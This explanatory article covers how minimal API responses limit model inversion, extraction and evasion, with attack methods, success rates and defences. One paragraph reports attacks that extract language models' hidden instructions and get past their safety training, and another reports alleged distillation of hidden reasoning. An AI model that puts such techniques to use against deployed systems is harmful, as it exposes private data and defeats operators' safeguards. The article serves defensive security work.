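# Minimal API responses and the protection of model weights against inversion, extraction and evasion

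## What a model's interface returns, and why smaller responses leak less

Minimal API responses are a security measure for machine-learning systems. The operator sets up a model's interface to return only the fields and precision that the caller's task needs. For example, a shop that wants to know whether a payment looks fraudulent gets a yes or a no, without a probability to seven decimal places. People who can query a model can use its answers to reconstruct private training data, build a copy of the model, or find inputs that fool it, and minimal responses give them less information for these attacks. Operators combine this measure with protecting the stored model, since someone who has the files doesn't need the interface.

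### From weights to a response

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from roughly arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the function's outputs fit the training data. The architecture, which the developers choose beforehand, determines how a computer multiplies and adds the weights to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model without its owner. Most users have neither. Their programs reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which takes an input and returns a response made of named fields. The operator decides what goes into those fields.

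Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, foxes and dogs. Its last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit: say 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for fox and 0.1 for dog. Logits are hard to read, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_k))

Here z_i is the logit of class i and k is the number of classes. In the example, the confidence scores are 66, 24 and 10 per cent, and the class with the highest score, "cat", is the hard label. The operator could return the logits, all the scores, rounded scores, only the top score, or only the hard label.

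A language model works in much the same way, except that its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. For each position in the text, the model computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The API may return only the text, or it may add logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens. Many newer models also write a reasoning trace before the final answer, which providers now mostly hide or summarise. Other services return an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, so that a search program can compare two documents by comparing their lists.

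An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read responses. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, and can therefore obtain every intermediate computation as well as gradients, which measure how much an output would change if one pixel of the input, or one weight, changed slightly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "gray-box" for attacks that fall between these, such as those by someone who knows the architecture but lacks the weights. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a scale from "closed box" to "open box" and warns that even a detail such as the shape of the input data helps an attacker move toward the open end.

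### Inversion, extraction, theft and evasion

Model inversion means reconstructing private inputs or training data from a model's outputs or weights. Suppose an office door opens for staff whose faces a camera recognises. An attacker who can query the recogniser, and who knows only an employee's name, adjusts a synthetic picture until the recogniser gives that name a high score. The resulting picture is a likeness of the employee. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this sort of inversion yields images similar to those in the training set but cannot directly return the training images. They separately list a related attack, membership inference, in which the attacker only wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data.

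In model extraction, an attacker tries to copy the model. For example, a rival of a paid house-valuation service could submit thousands of invented houses, record the estimates and fit its own model to them. The copy may reproduce the original's parameters or only its behaviour. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Distillation is often legitimate, as when a company wants a small, cheap version of its own large model. An extraction attack uses the same procedure without the owner's consent.

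A technician with server access can steal an exact model by copying its weight files to a portable drive, without inferring anything from the model's responses. Trimming the API's responses does not prevent this, which is one reason to distinguish theft from extraction, even though both end with someone else running the model.

An evasion attack makes small changes only to the input, so that the model misjudges it. For example, a spammer swaps a few words in an advertisement until the filter lets it through, while human readers still understand the offer. Vassilev and colleagues trace early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. They also describe physical attacks, such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs.

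Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is frequently a step toward another attack, because an attacker with a good copy of a model, called a surrogate model, can study the copy with white-box methods. The spammer of the last paragraph could train a surrogate of the filter, use its gradients to find which words matter most, and only then send a message to the real filter. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey that classifies attacks by whether they run from model to data or from model to model, makes the same connection for privacy, since a successful extraction enables inversion and the recovery of training data.

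### The advice of April 2024

On 15 April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which it wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under the heading "Protect model weights", the agencies tell operators to harden the interfaces that give access to the weights, so that an adversary has more difficulty extracting them. For example, operators should make model inversion harder by ensuring that their APIs return "only the minimal data required for the task". The agencies give no figures and cite no study for this recommendation. The other items under the heading concern hardware and the isolation of storage.

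*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems built by someone else, especially organisations with a lot to lose. CISA's accompanying announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, is addressed to the same audience. The guidance is not for organisations that only use a system others have deployed.

The sentence is oddly placed, since inversion recovers data and the heading is about stealing weights. A separate heading on API security covers authentication, encryption and input checking, but not outputs. Inversion and extraction are connected in several ways, though the drafting is perhaps a little loose, and a reader could conclude that the agencies confused the two.

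Training computes a model's weights from data, and some of that data can be recovered from the weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Haim and others, who reconstructed training examples of a yes-or-no neural network classifier from its parameters. A thief who gets the weights may therefore get private records too. In their conclusion, the NSA and its partners also count "potentially sensitive training data" among the things that weights represent.

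The interface gives a narrower view of the weights. Every response is computed from them, so it is some evidence about them and, through them, about the training data. The parent document of the 2024 advice, NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, says that attackers may reconstruct a model's functionality or its training data, either directly, by acquiring the weights, or indirectly, by querying the model. The same response fields serve both purposes. A list of precise scores that helps someone reconstruct a face also helps them fit a surrogate model, and if the surrogate is good enough, they can use its gradients to reconstruct faces.

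Many third-party models are public downloads. If an organisation that the agencies address runs one unchanged, an attacker can download the same weights and study them without the API, so short responses add little protection for the original training data. The operator can still protect whatever is private to the installation, such as further training on company records or the documents and instructions that the system receives while it runs.

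### Why the full response is never safer

The case for returning less does not depend on any particular attack, because anyone who has the full response can work out the reduced one. For example, an attacker who receives a thousand class scores can get the label by taking the class with the highest score. They can therefore run any attack that needs only labels, and it will succeed exactly as often as it would if the model returned only labels. This holds for any goal and any number of queries. Usually the attacker can do more with scores, because they can also use the information that the label omits.

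The same reasoning applies to a score with two decimals compared with one with seven, and to the top five classes compared with the full list. It also applies to text compared with logits, because someone who sees the logits can sample tokens from them. The general version is the data processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing a response cannot increase the information it carries about a secret.

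This argument shows that labels leak no more than scores, but not how large the difference is. The difference may be huge for one attack and zero for another, and some inversion, extraction and evasion attacks succeed with labels alone. The argument also cannot rank two responses when neither can be computed from the other. For example, an outsider generally cannot compute a model's label from its embedding without the layers in between, and certainly cannot compute the embedding from the label. An operator who wants to return an embedding instead of scores therefore needs experiments to determine whether the change reduces leakage.

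The size of a single response can also understate how much an interface leaks. A fraud detector might return only whether a payment's score lies above a threshold that the caller chooses. Each response is a single yes or no, but a caller who resubmits the same payment and halves the interval each time can find the score to within about a thousandth of its range in ten queries, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Leakage should therefore be measured over all queries, and this total has a simple bound.

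### Counting the bits

If an interface can return M different responses, each response carries at most log₂ M bits. With n queries there are at most M^n possible transcripts, so a transcript carries at most n × log₂ M bits. This limit holds however the attacker chooses the inputs, because each input depends only on the attacker's plan and the earlier responses, and so adds no new information. Now suppose the secret is a file of W bits, with every possible file equally likely. To be certain of recovering it, the attacker needs at least as many possible transcripts as there are files, which requires n × log₂ M ≥ W. If the transcript falls k bits short, the chance of naming the right file is at most 1 in 2^k, which is below one in a thousand when k is 10.

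Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, work with a finer quantity, the mutual information I between a response and the secret. This is the number of bits that a response carries *about the secret*, often far fewer than it carries in all. A yes that the attacker could have predicted with 99 per cent certainty is one bit long, but the answer to such a question is worth only about 0.08 bits on average. For a secret with K equally likely values and a tolerated failure rate ε, they derive this floor on the number of queries N:

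N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) / I

Put in words, halving what each response gives away roughly doubles the least number of queries. (Their headline formula, log₂(1/ε) / I, needs more care. One noiseless answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit and settles the matter for good, whereas that formula with ε at one in a thousand would demand ten. It suits noisy answers, which the attacker has to average.)

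In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a label carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while a vector of 1,000 scores at 32 bits each carries at most 32,000. If the model has a billion 16-bit weights that can't be compressed, recovering them exactly takes at least about 1.6 billion queries when the API returns labels, and at least 500,000 when it returns full scores. Much of this difference comes from the precision of the scores. If the operator rounds every score down to a whole percentage, the scores total at most 100 percentage points, and the vector can carry at most about 480 bits.

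For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token carries at most 16.6 bits of information, while a full vector of 16-bit logits carries at most 1.6 million bits.

| One response | Most bits it can carry | Fewest responses that can hold 16 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Label out of 1,000 classes | about 10 | about 1.6 billion |
| 1,000 scores in whole percentages | about 480 | about 33 million |
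| 1,000 scores of 32 bits | 32,000 | 500,000 |
| One token out of 100,000 | 16.6 | about 960 million |
| 100,000 logits of 16 bits | 1.6 million | 10,000 |

A chat service returns many tokens per answer, so the last two rows of the table are more relevant to it. An answer of 500 tokens carries at most about 8,300 bits, and an attacker would need about 1.9 million such answers to collect 16 billion bits. If the API returned the full logits at each of the 500 positions, twenty answers would carry that many bits. An attacker still might not be able to compute a billion weights from those twenty answers, because the logits at neighbouring positions share much of their information, and even a transcript that determined the weights might leave an equation too hard to solve. The table gives only lower bounds, and an actual attack could need far more answers.

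The count also covers only the fields that the operator means to return. An attacker can also observe response times, error messages and the length of an answer, and Kaneko and Baldwin mention latency patterns as one such source of information. If an operator returns only a label but the delay depends on the input, the delay gives the attacker information beyond the label.

### What a floor on exact copying leaves open

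An operator worried about exact copies of a large model can take quite a lot of comfort from a figure like 1.6 billion queries. Vassilev and colleagues go further and report, citing work by Jagielski and others, that exact extraction through queries is impossible. One reason is that swapping two neurons within a layer, together with their connections, changes the weight file but leaves every output the same, so no query can reveal which of the two files the owner has.

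But the floor assumes that the weights are incompressible, so that an attacker can predict nothing about them, and real attackers often can. If a company adjusted a public model, the attacker already has most of the 16 billion bits and needs only the adjustment. The floor is also low for small models. A credit-scoring formula with twenty 32-bit weights contains 640 bits, so even at one bit per response the floor is 640 queries, which a script can send in minutes.

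More important, hardly anyone needs an exact copy. A rival wants a model that does the same work about as well, and most of the 16 billion bits are irrelevant to that. Only experiments can show how many queries a useful copy takes, but the number is usually far below the minimum for an exact copy. Governments now treat such copying as a practical matter. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which co-wrote the 2024 advice, accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, quotes the agencies as calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

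The agencies allege that particular companies trained student models on another model's answers, and on its hidden reasoning where prompts could reveal it. Customers of a chat service pay for the answer, so even the most minimal response contains it. Consistent with this, the steps ExecutiveGov lists from the advisory are mostly measures other than smaller responses, such as watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information between providers, and subtly altering the outputs sent to suspected copiers.

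The bit count is even less reassuring when the secret is small. Whether a certain patient took part in a study of a rare disease is one bit, so any label is large enough to hold it. A 16-digit card number is at most 53 bits, which fits in four tokens of text. An evader also needs little information. The spammer wants just one message to get through, and learns from each attempt whether it did. A low ceiling per response does little to prevent these attacks, because they use only a tiny part of it.

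Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven language models to extract hidden instructions, get past safety training, and recover text the models should have unlearned. Success took about a thousand queries with the answer tokens alone, about a hundred with logits added, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Withholding logits therefore increased the number of queries only about tenfold, even though, by the count above, a full vector of logits can carry nearly 100,000 times as many bits as one token. That upper limit is a poor guide to how much an operator gains by trimming responses, and an attacker with a script can easily send a thousand queries. The NCSC, which gives similar advice, expects more detailed outputs to make a successful attack more likely, but it also says that some attacks need only the bare output, although they are technically harder to carry out.

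## Model inversion: reconstructing training data from a classifier

Model inversion started with a drug dose. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Matt Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that recommends how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient should take. The model's inputs include ordinary medical details and some genetic markers. An attacker who knows a patient's dose and ordinary details, but not the genes, can run the model once for each possible genotype and see which one produces the right dose. Bayes' rule combines that comparison with how common each genotype is:

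P(genotype | dose, background) ∝ P(genotype) × P(dose | genotype, background)

Suppose the model predicts 21, 35 and 49 milligrams a week for three variants of a gene, and the patient takes 34. The middle variant is by far the most likely, unless it is very rare.

Trimming the response can't prevent this attack, because the dose is what the doctor asked for. The attack also doesn't require the patient to have been in the training data. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls it attribute inference, and reserves "model inversion" for reconstructing examples typical of the training data. The paper also mentions later work on when such inference is no better than ordinary statistical guessing. If nearly everyone in a population has the same variant, an attacker can guess it without the model, so the model does harm only to the extent that it improves the guess.

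Even a yes-or-no answer can narrow down a private attribute. Jin and colleagues give the example of a health service that recommends insulin. Someone who sees the recommendation on a shared screen and knows the user's age, sex and height can work out which body mass index values would have led to it.

### Climbing the score

In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues turned to faces, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. Their attack draws a likeness of someone whom a face recogniser knows by name, in four steps:

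1. Start from a blank picture, to which the recogniser gives a very low score for the target person.
2. Find out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise that score. These slopes together are the gradient.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising, and keep the best picture.

Each step replaces the picture x with x + η∇f(x), where f(x) is the target's score, ∇f(x) is its gradient and η is the step size. An attacker with the weights can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass. Without them, the attacker can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time, querying again and noting the difference in score. For a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, this takes 10,001 queries per step, one for the unchanged picture and one for each pixel.

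The attack produced recognisable faces. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes them as low-resolution greyscale faces from shallow models, a setting quite far from a modern recogniser of colour photographs.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding the scores, and coarse rounding stopped their attack. Early in the attack, changing one pixel might move the target's score only from 0.0012 to 0.0013. An API that returns two decimals reports 0.00 both times, so the attacker sees no slope. But the rounded score still has to jump from 0.00 to 0.01 somewhere, and an attacker who finds where it jumps learns something about the slope. Label-only attacks use the same idea, since a label is the coarsest possible rounding. Rounding has also been proposed against attackers who want the model's parameters, where the arithmetic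 is different.

### Searching only among realistic faces

Adjusting an image's pixels to raise the classifier's score works poorly on deep networks, because almost every arrangement of pixels looks like static, and many of these score highly without resembling anyone. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues searched only among images that look like faces in *The Secret Revealer* (2020).

Their attacker first collects public photographs of other people and trains an image generator on them. The generator G turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into a picture G(z). Changing z changes the face, but the result remains a face. The attacker then looks for the z that minimises

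L_cls(f(G(z)), t) + λ × L_prior(z)

Here f is the target model and t is the target person. The term L_cls is small when the model assigns the picture to t, L_prior is small when the picture looks realistic, and λ sets the balance between them.

Peng and colleagues looked into why this works so well. They found that the gradient with respect to the pixels is mostly noise, even when the attack succeeds. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is

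∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇_x L

where x is the picture and the matrix J records how each number in z changes each pixel. Multiplying by Jᵀ keeps only those parts of the pixel gradient that the generator can act on, and the rest drops out. To measure how much survives, they took the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the directions the generator can produce. A random direction scores about √(k/d), with k latent numbers and d pixel values. For 512 latent numbers and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.06. The gradients of ordinarily trained models scored only slightly higher than random ones, so the attack runs on a small useful remainder.

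The generator also reduces the number of queries an attacker needs without the weights. Estimating a slope for each of 150,528 pixel values takes 150,529 queries, while estimating one for each of 512 latent numbers takes 513.

Zhang and colleagues' attacker had to train a generator. In *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022), Struppek and colleagues used a ready-made one, which can be reused against different target models without retraining. The attacker samples many latent vectors, improves the promising ones with the target model's gradients, and then uses a robust selection step to make a lucky high score less likely to decide the result. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer ran this attack on a large undefended network that recognises 530 celebrities from the FaceScrub dataset. The generator was trained only on photographs of other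 people, but a separate classifier identified the right celebrity in 88 per cent of the reconstructions.

### Scores only, then labels only

All of this assumes that the attacker has the weights. An attacker who sees only scores can still search the generator's latent space, but needs another way to choose each step. Han and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trained a program to do this. It proposes a change to the latent vector, submits the resulting picture to the classifier, and gets a reward based on the target person's score.

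An attacker who sees only labels can tell whether an image has crossed the model's decision boundary, but not whether it is getting closer to the target. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla et al., 2022) describes an attack that works despite this limit. The attacker starts with any generated face that the model labels as the target, then queries the model with faces generated from points on a small sphere around the first face's latent vector. If some of these faces lose the target label, the attacker moves away from their points. Once every point on the sphere keeps the label, the attacker repeats the process with a larger sphere. The search ends up deep inside the region the model assigns to the target, where faces tend to resemble that person more.

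*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen et al., 2023), usually known as LOKT, describes a different attack. The attacker uses the target's labels to train a surrogate model, then attacks the surrogate using the surrogate's gradients. One set of queries produces a surrogate that covers everyone the target can recognise, whereas boundary repulsion needs new queries for each person.

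These attacks are hard to compare from their original papers, which use different datasets and target models. Liu and Zhu (2026) ran several of them on the same models in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*. They counted a reconstruction as a success only if both the target model and a separately trained classifier classified it as the intended person.

| Data | People | Success with scores (reinforcement learning) | Success with labels (boundary repulsion) |
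|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 64 by 64 pixels | 530 | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Palmprints | 50 | 54.0% | 20.0% |
| Irises | 150 | 90.7% | 66.0% |

Removing the scores made little difference for faces, cut the success rate by more than half for palmprints, and left two thirds of the irises exposed. The differences partly reflect the two algorithms. An attacker with scores can also run boundary repulsion, so the gap measures what these particular attacks gained from scores, not the most any attacker could gain.

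The attacks also differ in how many queries they need. Liu and Zhu allowed reinforcement learning up to 10,000 rounds per person, and boundary repulsion 100,000 queries per person, not counting those used to find a starting face. Boundary repulsion, which needs only labels, therefore took about 53 million queries for all 530 faces. An operator who returns labels can reasonably expect to notice that many, though an attacker who wants only one face needs far fewer. LOKT, which doesn't need a separate set of queries for each person, did badly in some of these tests. On palmprint models with low-precision weights, it recovered between 4 and 10 per cent of the people.

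Some papers report that attacks using scores or labels do better than white-box attacks, which use the weights. Torp and colleagues warn that these comparisons used early white-box attacks on low-resolution pictures, and they expect recent high-resolution white-box attacks to do better. Their own 88 per cent success rate doesn't settle which kind is better, because it comes from a different network, larger pictures and a looser definition of success than Liu and Zhu's 57.9 per cent. It is clearer that a label-only interface does not prevent inversion of small face pictures, though the same success rate may not hold for large ones.

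### What the weights add

An attacker with the weights can compute exact gradients as often as they like. Peng and colleagues used this to improve several existing attacks. They averaged the gradients for many slightly altered copies of the current reconstruction, which partly cancelled out the noise.

An attacker who holds the weights can also run as many trials as computing time allows, and no operator can log or limit them. These trials are useful because the success of an inversion attack depends heavily on its settings. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed Plug and Play in two simple ways, replacing the function that the attack minimises and making its initial steps ten times larger. The success rate on an undefended FaceScrub model rose from 82 to 97 per cent. They picked the best variant using a classifier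 trained to recognise the people under attack, which a real attacker usually doesn't have. However, an attacker with the weights can still run all the variants and compare the resulting images by eye.

The weights can also give away individual training pictures, as in the attack on yes-or-no classifiers mentioned earlier. Haim and colleagues, who tried it on small networks, describe it in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). The method rests on a theorem about certain networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. If training continues long after such a network classifies every example correctly, the weights approach, up to their overall scale, a solution of this equation:

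θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇_θ f(θ; x_i)

Here θ is the full list of weights, x_i is the i-th training picture, y_i is its label (+1 or −1), f is the network's output and λ_i is a non-negative number. The equation expresses the weights as a sum of contributions from training examples. A thief who knows θ can compute the gradient for any picture, so they can start with random pictures and λ's and adjust both until the right-hand side matches the weights.

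This method can recover only some of the training data. Under the theorem, λ_i is zero for every picture except those closest to the boundary between yes and no, so the others contribute nothing to the sum. For a large network trained on millions of pictures, the equation also has far more unknowns, and training rarely runs long enough for the equation to hold well. But the owner of a small model trained on a few hundred medical scans has good reason to guard the weight file as if it contained some of the scans.

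### Disputes about what counts as success

Researchers can't look at every reconstruction, so they usually train a second classifier on images of the same people and use it to identify who each reconstruction shows. Ho and colleagues (2025), who studied how researchers evaluate inversion, argue that this inflates the success rates. A picture can contain patterns that classifiers respond to but people don't see. If the second classifier responds to the same patterns as the target model, it may match a picture to a person even when the picture doesn't look like anyone in particular.

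The target model's own classifications are a poor measure of whether a reconstruction has succeeded. In one of Liu and Zhu's palmprint experiments, the target assigned images produced by boundary repulsion to the right person 94 per cent of the time, while a separate classifier did so only 20 per cent of the time.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether the separate classifier is reliable. They had two classifiers judge the same reconstructions, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers alter the training pictures to mislead the model and teach it the right answer anyway, so that it relies more on features that people can see. When the adversarially trained classifier replaced the ordinary one as judge, the success rate for the undefended FaceScrub model fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The rate rose from 46 to 52 per cent on CelebA, another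 face dataset, and from 43 to 90 per cent for a FaceScrub target that had itself had adversarial training.

So Ho and colleagues are right that the standard judge can overstate success, by nearly half in the first of these cases, but it can also understate it. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as correct, and readers should probably treat any single success rate in this field as accurate to within a factor of two.

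A separate objection is that inversion recovers a typical member of a class and not anybody's actual data. Torp and colleagues found evidence for this by deleting more than 97 per cent of the pixels in every training photograph before training, using a method that chose which pixels to keep so that the model could still learn. The attack still recovered the right person 59 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for a model of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The model never received the missing pixels, so they can't have come from the training photographs. The generator filled them in from general patterns in faces, guided by what the model had learned about the person's face.

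In face recognition, reconstructing a typical member of a class is still a privacy risk, because each class is one person and the result is a likeness of that person. Someone who wants to know what a named person looks like doesn't need it to match a particular photograph. The risk is lower when a class covers many people. The typical image in a class called "pneumonia" shows what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, which is in any textbook. An operator can therefore judge much of the risk by checking whether any class represents an individual or a very small group.

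### Membership inference from labels

Membership inference needs no reconstruction, because the attacker already has the record, such as a patient's scan. The simplest version submits the record and guesses "member" if the model gives the right label, because models do better on examples they trained on. If half the candidates are members, the guess is right with probability

½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

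The accuracies reported by Torp and colleagues show how much this varies. Their ordinary FaceScrub model was right on 100 per cent of its training photographs and 95.8 per cent of new ones, so the membership guess is right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They also trained a model on the same photographs with shuffled names, which it could only memorise. That model was right on 99.6 per cent of the training photographs and 0.1 per cent of new ones. An attacker who knows a photograph and its shuffled name would guess membership correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, from labels alone.

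Plug and Play failed completely on this second model, because a network trained on shuffled names learns no consistent link between a name and a face. Resistance to inversion is therefore not evidence of resistance to membership inference, so an operator has to test for both.

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo and colleagues went beyond this simple guess. Their attacker also submits altered copies of the record, for example shifted or with added noise, and observes how much alteration it takes to change the label. It tends to take more for a training example, because training pushes the decision boundary away from it. The attacker can therefore measure the distance to the boundary and use it in place of a confidence score. Defences that hide or distort the scores but leave the labels unchanged don't stop this attack. Liu and Zhu describe an inversion attack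 based on the same principle, which estimates the missing scores from distances to the boundary and then proceeds as if the API had returned them.

### Differential privacy and smoothed labels

Since labels alone are enough for these attacks, some defences change the model's training instead of its responses. Differential privacy is the one with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models,

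P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that adding or removing one record hardly changes which model training is likely to produce. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who wrongly names 1 per cent of outsiders as members can correctly name at most 2.7 per cent of the members. Unlike any restriction on the interface, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker does with the model, even if they steal the weights. The usual method is DP-SGD, which limits how much each example can influence a training step and then adds random noise.

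But the guarantee covers single records, and a face recogniser learns each person from many photographs. Liu and Zhu's FaceScrub split has about 64 training photographs per person. For all of a person's photographs together, ε is about 64 times larger, which makes a strong guarantee meaningless. The model can keep each photograph private and still learn the person's face, which it must do to recognise them.

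Strong differential privacy settings also make a model less accurate, which in medicine can seriously harm patients. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated treatment with differentially private dose models and found that the settings strong enough to stop their attack would have exposed patients to more strokes, bleeding and deaths.

Jin and colleagues compared DP-SGD with a defence that changes how the model answers but not how it is trained. For each query, the server makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Other researchers developed this method, randomised smoothing, to protect models against small malicious changes to their inputs. Except for a small probability of error, the label is provably the same for all inputs within some distance of the original, so an observer can learn almost nothing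 from it about which of those inputs the user sent.

Boundary repulsion relies on labels that change when the attacker slightly alters the image. On a face classifier, smoothing reduced the attack's success rate from 73 per cent to as little as 4 per cent. At a setting where the attack succeeded 21 per cent of the time, the classifier was still 98.4 per cent accurate, while DP-SGD lowered accuracy to 61.7 per cent for about the same protection. Smoothing helped less against attribute inference, where the range of values consistent with a label grew from a median length of 23.5 to about 30.

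These results are promising for operators who already return only labels, although every query requires many runs of the model. They may overstate the defence's strength, because a smoothed classifier still has a boundary, and an attacker who knows about the smoothing could use larger perturbations to find it. Smith and colleagues' work on white-box attacks shows how much such an adjustment can matter.

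### Defences that only seemed to hide the data

Several other defences are based on the idea that a model leaks because its internal calculations depend too closely on its training pictures. Mutual Information Defense (MID) passes each picture through a narrow layer and penalises the information about the picture that gets through. Bilateral Dependency Optimization (BiDO) penalises statistical dependence between the input and the model's intermediate layers, while rewarding dependence between those layers and the output. TL-DMI, a transfer-learning defence, starts from a network trained on public data, freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones on private pictures. Other defences interfere with the gradients the attack depends on. NegLS trains the model to be overconfident, which makes its gradients very small, and Trap-MID plants false patterns for the attack to find.

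Smith and colleagues ran Plug and Play against all of these, first with its standard settings and then with the larger steps and the replaced function. The table shows a variant's success rate when it was higher than the standard attack's.

| FaceScrub model | Accuracy on new photographs | Standard attack | Best of standard and adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
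| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS appeared to be an excellent defence against model inversion under the attack's original settings, but changing those settings made it less effective. Its gradients were small, but the model still contained information about the training data. TL-DMI kept more of its advantage when the settings changed, but it reduced accuracy by about five points.

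Torp and colleagues argue that the defences that help work for a different reason from the one their inventors gave. When they measured the dependence that BiDO is supposed to reduce, they found slightly more of it in the defended model than in an undefended one. They then retrained BiDO with a different penalty, which reduced the measure from about 74 to 2 in the earliest layer they examined, but inversion succeeded slightly more often, in 82 per cent of cases instead of 78.

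Their own explanation concerns the features the model uses. A classifier can recognise someone by the shape of the nose, or by faint pixel patterns that differ between people but that nobody can see. Researchers call such patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the picture can erase or reverse them. A model that relies on them can be accurate, but an attacker who inverts it recovers patterns that don't look like a face.

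To test this, Torp and colleagues trained models to use non-robust features. During training they took a picture of one person, added an invisible change that made the model mistake it for someone else, and rewarded the model for the mistake. This is the anti-adversarial training in the last row of the table. They gave this treatment to five of ten networks, chosen at random. Of the reconstructions from the untreated networks, 84 per cent succeeded, compared with 6.5 per cent from the treated ones. That is much better evidence than a correlation between defences, although it all comes from image classifiers.

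Defences against inversion also make the model easier to fool. Across MID, BiDO, TL-DMI and undefended models, Torp and colleagues could predict the inversion success rate almost perfectly from accuracy on clean and maliciously altered pictures. They thought that gradient-blocking defences like NegLS were exceptions, but Smith and colleagues found that the relationship holds for those too, though more loosely, once they adapted the attack and used the adversarially trained judge. Peng and colleagues' work suggests a reason for the relationship. Training against malicious changes gives a model gradients that follow visible features of the face, which a generator can turn into a picture. But when Smith and colleagues tested Peng and colleagues' measure of this alignment, it predicted inversion success much less well than robustness did, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

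How much the trade-off matters depends on how robust the model was to begin with. The extra weakness in these experiments shows up only for changes smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. At the standard test size of about eight levels, the undefended model already misclassifies everything, so its owner has little robustness left to lose. An operator who has used adversarial training is in a harder position, because attacks on the FaceScrub model with that training, mentioned above, recovered a recognisable face nine times in ten, according to the adversarially trained judge.

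### Storing the weights with less precision

Many operators store weights with fewer bits to save memory, a practice called quantization. This produces a different model with different answers, and Liu and Zhu point out that these may carry more or less information about the inputs. Quantization therefore may not hide private data as rounding a score does. Rounding a score discards part of an existing answer, so the argument that processing a response never adds information applies to it but not to quantization.

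In the palmprint experiments, reducing weights and activations (the intermediate values) to 8 or 6 bits hardly changed the estimate of how much the predictions revealed about the inputs. At 4 bits, the estimate fell from 3.8 to 2.7 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Attack success did not fall steadily as precision was reduced. With access to scores, a reinforcement learning attack recovered 54 per cent of the palmprints at full precision, 40 per cent at 8 bits, 28 per cent at 6 bits and 32 per cent at 4 bits, where the model's accuracy had dropped to 60 per cent.

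Quantization also blocked a white-box attack that Liu and Zhu tried, because a rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere and passes no gradient back. After NegLS, counting this as protection would be rash. Liu and Zhu's own training method replaces the missing slopes with smooth approximations, and a thief with the weights could try doing the same.

They used that method to recover the accuracy lost at 4 bits while discouraging the model from separating people more sharply than necessary. On palmprints, accuracy returned to 96.6 per cent, and the reinforcement learning attack succeeded for 26 per cent of people, about half the rate at full precision. On irises, accuracy returned to 92.7 per cent, but the attack still recovered 86.7 per cent of the people.

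## Recovering prompts and training text from language models

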